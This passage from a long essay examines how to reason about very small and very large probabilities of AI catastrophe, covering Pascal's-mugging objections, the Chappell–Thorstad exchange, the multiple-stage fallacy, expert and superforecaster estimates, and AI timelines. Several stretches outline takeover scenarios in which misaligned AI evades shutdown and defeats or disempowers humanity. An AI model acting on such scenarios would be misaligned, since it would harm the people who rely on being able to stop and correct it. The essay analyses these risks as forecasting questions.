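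Carey also accuses Matthews of confusing deep uncertainty with deep scepticism, and says that people who are unsure should guess closer to 50%. That doesn't always hold, since being unsure about a lottery doesn't give you an even chance of winning. But he is right that Matthews didn't have to choose between 10^-17 and 10^-66. If you think each figure equally likely to be correct, your probability is their average, about 5 × 10^-18, which depends almost entirely on the larger figure and how much you trust it.

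One of Carey's readers, who had attended the conference, replied that Matthews had attributed the argument only to people he met, not to MIRI, and that those people did make it. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky likewise recalls that most of the MIRI supporters he met between 2007 and 2011 told him that even an "infinitesimal chance of success" would make MIRI the best charity. For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them, although MIRI consistently opposed such arguments. His 2014 essay ends with a note, included at MIRI's request, that MIRI believes it is working on a high-probability risk.

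So Carey was right about the organisation, and Matthews about the people he had talked to. Karnofsky later came to support work on AI risk, but for a different reason. He had assumed that experts must have strong arguments against it, and the reaction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* convinced him that they didn't.

The accusation was still current in 2026. That April the writer Cory Doctorow shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Bengio insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Doctorow compares this to Pascal's wager that you should believe in God because you stand to gain an eternity in heaven and risk only finite losses. He asks how anybody would know they had lost such a bet. The world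 has spent $1.4 trillion on AI, he writes, and if another $2–3 trillion doesn't produce a godlike AI, its believers can always ask for more.

But that money pays for building AI, so the question is better put to investors than to Bengio, whose organisation LawZero is trying to make AI safe. Doctorow also describes Bengio as "very certain" that superhuman AI is coming, and someone who is very certain isn't betting on a tiny probability. Doctorow doesn't believe current methods will lead to intelligence at all. They disagree about how likely the danger is, which has little to do with Pascal's mugging.

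The blogger Ozy Brennan makes this point more generally in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, on the blog Thing of Things. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. Their answers were figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%, but never one in a sextillion (10^-21). Brennan suspects groupthink and notes that people who find the evidence unconvincing go into other work, but says even they would give about 1% if forced to pick a number. Reasoning about a probability of that size, which is roughly the share of people with red hair, requires no special philosophy.

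A reader who works in AI safety replied that a better version of the objection is that a typical person may be able to change the risk only by a vanishingly small amount, even if the risk is large. Brennan's survey doesn't answer this version, because it covered only the size of the risk.

### Chappell and Thorstad on a 1% credence

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (October 2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued that a 1% credence is enough even for claims about the very distant future. He starts from Ord and colleagues' point that a safety argument may be flawed. Suppose you have 99% credence in a model on which little is at stake, and 1% in a model on which an astronomical amount is. The second model almost entirely determines the expected value, unless another scenario with the stakes reversed cancels it out.

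One of Chappell's targets is a 2022 paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, forever, it will survive four more centuries on average. Making this century perfectly safe would raise that to five, a gain of one century. An astronomical gain requires what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, removing this century's risk would gain about 200,000 centuries. Even at 1% credence in the hypothesis, the expected gain would be 2,000 centuries. Thorstad had concluded that the hypothesis is "probably false", but Chappell objects that it would have to be *vanishingly* unlikely for the expected gain to be small.

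A reader called tobycrisford pointed out that believers in the hypothesis need some extreme probabilities of their own. If the risk is one in a thousand in the 50th century and then halves every century, it reaches about 10^-18 by the 100th, and who could be that sure? The reader later withdrew the objection. The risk could instead be 1/*N* in the *N*th century, which is one in a million in the millionth. That isn't overconfident after a million centuries of survival. The chance of lasting *N* centuries is then roughly 1/*N*, and the expected length of the future is proportional to

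1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which grows without limit. This answers the charge of overconfidence, but someone worried about Pascal's mugging won't find it comforting, because the sum becomes infinite only by including futures that are almost certain not to happen.

Thorstad (2025) replied in December in *The nontrivial probability gambit*, a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He objects to giving an implausible claim a respectable probability without new evidence and then relying on the size of the stakes to make the case. Anyone can invent endless rival claims. For example, everyone in the future might be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, or a dictator named Carol might torture all living beings. Inventing a benevolent Darryl to offset Carol would be silly, and the debate has to be about which of these futures is plausible.

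Thorstad adds that most strong claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude one another. In the versions of the time of perils hypothesis that yield the largest values, the risk is usually 10–20% this century, drops 10,000-fold or more within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million years or longer. He doesn't think it's obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10^-15. For the carols he would go below 10^-100, which seems overconfident. Counting alternatives would give a probability that low only for a scenario with more than 300 independent details, each as likely to be false as true, and the carols have only a few.

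His other complaint is that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, make this move again and again, and each use costs them orders of magnitude. He quotes a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who gives Bostrom's 10^52 future people a 0.01% chance of being right and supposes that some action lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-20:

10^52 × 10^-4 × 10^-20 = 10^28 lives

Each further assumption with a 1% chance of being true removes two zeros from the estimate. A dozen would leave 10,000 lives, which might still be just large enough to matter. But if the future holds 10^30 people, which is also in the range Thorstad mentions, the same calculation starts at a million lives, and three such assumptions reduce that to one life.

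Chappell replied in the comments under a copy of the Reflective Altruism post that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works and had used the 1% as an illustration for readers with priors like his own. He added that he had already allowed for reversed stakes, and that he didn't find the carols remotely as credible as the time of perils. Another commenter, David Mathers, attributed the difference to the fact that people generally want humanity to survive and will probably keep working towards it, while hardly anyone will work towards compulsory carols.

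Thorstad replied that his academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that most of them find the claims he criticizes even less plausible than he does, so he lets them supply their own probabilities. Chappell still thought the 2022 paper gave the impression that it was enough to show that the hypothesis was probably false.

Thorstad and Chappell dispute who misread whom, but their underlying disagreement is about the prior for the time of perils and who has to argue for it. Thorstad thinks the claim is initially implausible, so anyone who gives it more than a trivial probability must provide an extended argument. Chappell finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions implausible, such as his apparent assumption that nobody will colonize other star systems within two thousand years. He says that treating your own priors as the default is "just stacking the deck".

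Chappell is right that a 5% chance of something enormous can easily be worth acting on. But he admits in a footnote that he dismisses Pascalian muggers by giving them vanishingly low credence, and that he finds the longtermist scenarios much more credible. His rule therefore doesn't give a reason to take the time of perils more seriously than the mugger. That would take evidence about the time of perils, which is what Thorstad was asking for.

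### How small is too small?

People who want to ignore tiny probabilities have to say where the limit is. Thorstad lists three proposals: around 10^-5 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10^-6 from Borel, and 5 × 10^-16, or one in two quadrillion, from Monton. (He calls Monton's paper a defence of "fanaticism", the view that tiny chances of vast payoffs should decide what we do, but Monton argues against that view.)

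He also quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. They compare this with wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which nobody considers fanatical even though the risk of dying on such a ride is only about one in a million.

Greaves and MacAskill are talking about what society can do. If the benefit is proportional to the money, a single donation of $1,000 has a one-in-100-billion chance (10^-11), and the choice of limit matters much more:

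| Proposed limit | $1 billion (10^-5) | $1,000 (10^-11) |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet, about 10^-5 | borderline | ignore |
| Borel, 10^-6 | count | ignore |
| Monton, 5 × 10^-16 | count | count |

If a million donors each applied Borel's limit separately, they would all keep their $1,000, although together they could pay for something worth taking seriously under the same limit. Matthews's 10^-17 falls below all three limits.

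Thorstad thinks that once longtermists add enough doubtful assumptions about the far future, the probability of their best scenarios can fall below even Monton's limit. But those assumptions affect only the value of averting a catastrophe, not the chance of averting it. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $12,500 spent, not counting future people.

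## Very low and very high probabilities in the AI-risk debate

People hold one-in-a-million credences all the time without doing anything wrong. Before a stranger tells you his name, you should put the chance that he is called Mark Xu at about one in a million or less, simply because there are so many other names. In *Strong Evidence is Common* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Mark Xu uses this example to show how fast such a credence can change. He once told someone his name, and he guesses that they would then have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said the same. The rule for updating multiplies the old odds by the strength of the evidence:

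1/1,000,000 × 20,000,000 = 20

Two words provided evidence of 20 million to one. Xu thinks evidence this strong is common. Other examples are a Wikipedia page that names a country's capital, or a person telling you they can juggle.

The commenter who put human-level AI this century at one in a million would need evidence of about 2.3 million to one to get there from the surveyed experts' 70%. That is weaker than the evidence you get when a stranger says he is called Mark Xu. The strength of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A stranger's introduction is strong evidence because people who aren't called Mark Xu almost never say they are. The fact that computers couldn't do most human jobs in 2015 is hardly evidence either way, because you would expect it whether human-level AI was impossible or merely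 fifty years away.

Readers of Xu's post on the Effective Altruism Forum raised two further problems. One would have suspected a joke if Xu had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, even though that name isn't much rarer than his own. Another, Marcello Herreshoff, argued that evidence often makes an unlikely claim probable but seldom makes a probable claim certain. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged licence, no number of driving licences can make you more than 99.9% sure of anyone's name. Xu's listener needed only enough evidence to be about 95% sure of his name, which is much less than someone would need to be 99.9999% sure that AI won't arrive.

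### Long conjunctions

You can also reach a tiny probability by multiplying larger ones. Alex Gordon-Brown, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as AGB, made this argument in response to people who say we can't be more than 99% sure that humanity will die out within a billion years. He suspects that 1% feels like a natural minimum only because we talk in percentages. Thirty fair coins all land heads about once in a billion tries, and surviving a billion years might be similar. If civilization has a 50% chance of lasting the next 10,000 years, and a 50% chance of lasting each later period, with each period twice as long as the one before, then reaching a billion years takes between 16 and 17 periods. The chance of that is about 0.001%.

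Nor can you avoid extreme numbers by keeping every probability between 0.01% and 99.99%. A billion years is a million millennia, and if each has a 99.99% chance of going well, the chance that they all do is

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^-44

If you instead give civilization a 1% chance of surviving the whole billion years, its chance of surviving the average millennium must be about 99.9995%. Either choice requires extreme confidence about something. Gordon-Brown accepts that the second may be reasonable, because having already lasted 500,000 millennia would be overwhelming evidence that a civilization is durable.

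Brian Chau applied the same idea to AI in *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published in From the New World in 2024. He was writing about people who doubt every particular story of AI catastrophe but still give catastrophe in general a few percent chance. Chau points out that 20 coins all land heads less than once in a million tries, and 40 coins less than once in a trillion. He says large, complicated systems behave like this too. For example, a big random network almost always or almost never contains a path that visits every point once, depending on how densely connected it is, and neither outcome is nearly certain only in a narrow range of densities.

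Chau reports a reply to this from Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Nanda argues that however large the system is, the person reasoning about it is a small system and can be wrong. He is a firm atheist, for example, but wouldn't put the chance of changing his mind after long reflection as low as 10^-20.

The coins show why Nanda is mostly right. Twenty heads are that unlikely only if the flips are independent, so that one result tells you nothing about the next. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody has swapped in two-headed coins:

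0.99 × (1/2)^20 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%

With 40 flips the answer is still 1%, because a single fact about the coins determines the result of every flip. Similarly, if you are 90% sure that a network is too sparse to contain the path, your credence that it contains the path should be about 10%, even though the true chance is almost exactly 0 or 1.

Chau replies that a well-supported pattern should stand until someone finds contrary evidence or a definite flaw, much as komponisto had argued in *Advancing Certainty*. The pattern he cites is that every scientific and industrial revolution so far has slowed down long before producing anything like superintelligence. That's a reason to expect AI to slow down too, but there have been far too few such revolutions to support a probability of one in a million. Chau also finds it suspicious that people who argue like Nanda worry about machine learning and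 not theology. One of his readers had a simpler explanation, which is that he gives small probabilities to several specific disasters, such as an agent trained on the wrong goal or a person who builds a destructive system on purpose, and adds them up.

### Multiplying stages

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book in January 2026 and called its authors overconfident. He puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, which he gets by multiplying five numbers. There is a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe, and a 30% chance that better methods fail as well. After that there is a 40% chance that nobody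 shuts the AIs down following some near miss, and an 80% chance that they are able to defeat humanity:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that this is an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who multiply stages often don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough after assuming that the earlier ones went badly. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Finally, they tend to give each stage a middling probability, which makes any outcome look unlikely if the list is long enough. For example, twenty stages at 50% each give a total probability below one in a million.

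The same trick can also raise the estimated risk. Harms imagines taking each of the next hundred years separately and giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each one, because 99% sounds about right for a year nobody knows much about. Over the whole century, that works out to a 63% chance that everyone dies.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy, and says he estimated each stage assuming the earlier safeguards had failed. It's hard to tell whether he went far enough. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, that suggests the problem is difficult, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 60%, and the chance that nobody shuts the AIs down from 40% to 70%, would bring the total to 9%. Harms mentions two other routes, people misusing an obedient AI and humanity gradually losing control without a takeover. Bentham's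 Bulldog separately gives about an 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment.

These corrections matter, but they only multiply his estimate by three or four. Getting from 2.6% to one in a million would take four or five more independent stages, each with only a 10% chance of going badly.

### Near-certainty of doom

Alexander's argument ought to apply equally to people who are sure that AI will kill everyone. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. Suppose catastrophe is certain if Yampolskiy's argument is sound and 10% likely if it isn't. His estimate then requires him to be so confident in the argument that he gives it at most about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being unsound.

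Yudkowsky's estimate, usually given as above 95%, is much easier to defend. In a forum discussion of the book, one participant pointed out that 99% isn't very confident, since everybody is more certain than that about countless ordinary things. Another agreed, but asked how many of those things are disputed by several people as well informed as Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who puts the chance of disaster at around 50%. He couldn't think of any among his own beliefs. That seems like the right test. You can be 99% sure of your street address, for example, because nobody who has looked into it disagrees.

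Harms says that the charge of overconfidence misreads Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should believe this with more than 90% probability. Harms thinks a non-expert who reads one short book and becomes as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made an error. Their pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions and failing to find any.

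This is a fair defence of the book, since you can't refute an argument by objecting to how sure its author is. But the authors also want governments to stop AI development, and the value of stopping depends on how likely they are to be right. Their years of failing to solve the problem are stronger evidence that it is hard than that nobody else will solve it. Most of Yudkowsky's critics haven't had the same experience and can't easily check what it showed.

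Part of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different things. The book's title is about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence with modern methods. Three of the numbers behind the 2.6% concern whether anyone builds it, whether researchers find better methods, and whether people shut it down in time. If you leave those out, Bentham's Bulldog's estimate for the book's claim is about

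0.3 × 0.8 = 24%

That's still far from 95%, but it is also far from 2.6%.

Harms also thinks Bentham's Bulldog may be the more confident of the two sides. A 2.6% chance of catastrophe means odds of about 37 to 1 against it, while 95% means 19 to 1 in favour. A commenter answered that 2.6% is close to the median of 5% in a large survey of AI researchers, so it is hardly an extreme view. Bentham's Bulldog himself admits that doubt affects low estimates unevenly. Suppose you think the risk is 1%, and then decide that there's a 90% chance that this is correct, a 2% chance that the right figure is 30%, and an 8% chance that it is zero:

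0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% + 0.08 × 0% = 1.5%

Although you thought zero four times as likely to be right as 30%, your estimate went up by half.

### Estimates close to zero

The best-known low estimate belongs to Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. He has appeared in lists of such estimates at under 0.01% since April 2024, with the explanation that AI doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. These are very different claims, because on the figures Alexander used, the chance of such an asteroid in the next century is about one in a million, a hundred times lower than 0.01%. Axios reports that LeCun has more recently called any number a wild guess, though he still thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

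The looser figure is the easier one to check. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, gives 10–20%. If LeCun would accept Hinton's 10% should his own reasons prove wrong, he has to be more than 99.9% sure of them to stay under 0.01%. That isn't absurd, but it's a lot of confidence for someone whose two fellow prizewinners disagree with him. (Hinton also told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is only reporting a gut feeling, and presumably that includes him.)

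The software engineer Grady Booch went much further in 2023, saying that AI doom was as likely as all the oxygen in his room spontaneously moving into a corner and suffocating him. The oxygen scenario is a conjunction of nearly independent events. An ordinary room contains something like 10^26 oxygen molecules, so even the chance of finding all of them in one half of the room is about one half raised to the power of 10^26. The events in Alexander's story about the tornado and the lottery tickets are far more likely. Booch was surely exaggerating to make a point, but nobody could have evidence that the chance of AI doom is that low.

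Some people who build AI systems now give estimates a thousand times higher than LeCun's. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over similar fears, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026).

### The forecasting tournament

The most systematic attempt to put a number on the risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts on various dangers and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants made forecasts, discussed them and revised them over four stages, with incentives both to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

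Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* reports that superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while domain experts put it at 3%. Even the superforecasters' figure is 3,800 times one in a million, and extinction by AI requires much more than the arrival of AI.

But the tournament was awkward for Alexander too, because his own estimate was far higher than either group's. He wrote on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, that someone could have designed the study to make him sweat. Several participants commented that he needn't worry too much. One said that only about a third of his group took part in the discussion, and that one member thought no such catastrophe could happen unless God decided to end the world. A biologist had copied other people's answers on AI. Another participant complained from the opposite side that most of those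 worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially. These are a few volunteers' accounts, but they make it seem less likely that the medians came from months of careful argument.

When the organizers first checked the results, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Of the four AI questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, three were about scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

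| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' four forecasts all depended on how fast language models would improve, so they probably made one mistake that showed up four times, and multiplying the four probabilities to get about 1 in 32,000 exaggerates how badly they did. Events with a 2.3% chance should also happen about once in every 43 tries. The experts did better on AI but were also too pessimistic.

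Underestimating AI progress gives the superforecasters a reason to raise their 0.38% estimate, but only by a limited amount. The chance of extinction by AI is roughly the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. A forecaster who gave the arrival a 50% chance by 2100 and then learned that it was certain would double their estimate, from 0.38% to 0.76%. To get to 3%, they would also have to raise their estimate of the chance that the AI kills everyone once it arrives, which mathematics tests don't measure.

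The other results give little help in choosing between the two groups. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both overestimated progress in green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The organizers found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on existential risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and the experts gave it 9%.

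### One in a million in 2026

The evidence on whether human-level AI will arrive this century has changed a lot since the commenter's 2015 estimate. In the latest large survey of AI researchers to ask for dates, from 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. But when the researchers were asked about automating every occupation, which sounds almost the same, their 50% date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year gap as a sign of how much such surveys depend on their wording. Still, even the slower forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037, which is 100,000 times the commenter's figure for the whole century.

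*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey about policy, in which more than half of the researchers questioned want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't give a date for such AI, but researchers who want to slow or stop its development probably think it is possible.

The boldest recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Even someone who gave the lower figure only a 1% chance of being right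 would be left with a 0.35% chance of such AI before 2028, 3,500 times the commenter's estimate.

The group first expected too much progress and then too little, which suggests that its forecasts deserve wide margins. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, and later revised that figure to about 75%. In August 2026, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that, on their reading of METR's report, had happened by November.

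The graded predictions came from *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later. Ten years earlier, Alexander had put the chance of superintelligence by 2115 at only 25%.

Bentham's Bulldog also gave a high estimate of the danger, about one in three, in January 2026. That is fairly normal among people who work on these risks. In a survey of 59 of them the following month, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate is about eleven times the tournament experts' figure and nearly ninety times the superforecasters', although the tournament counted only extinction, and people can lose control of their future without dying out.
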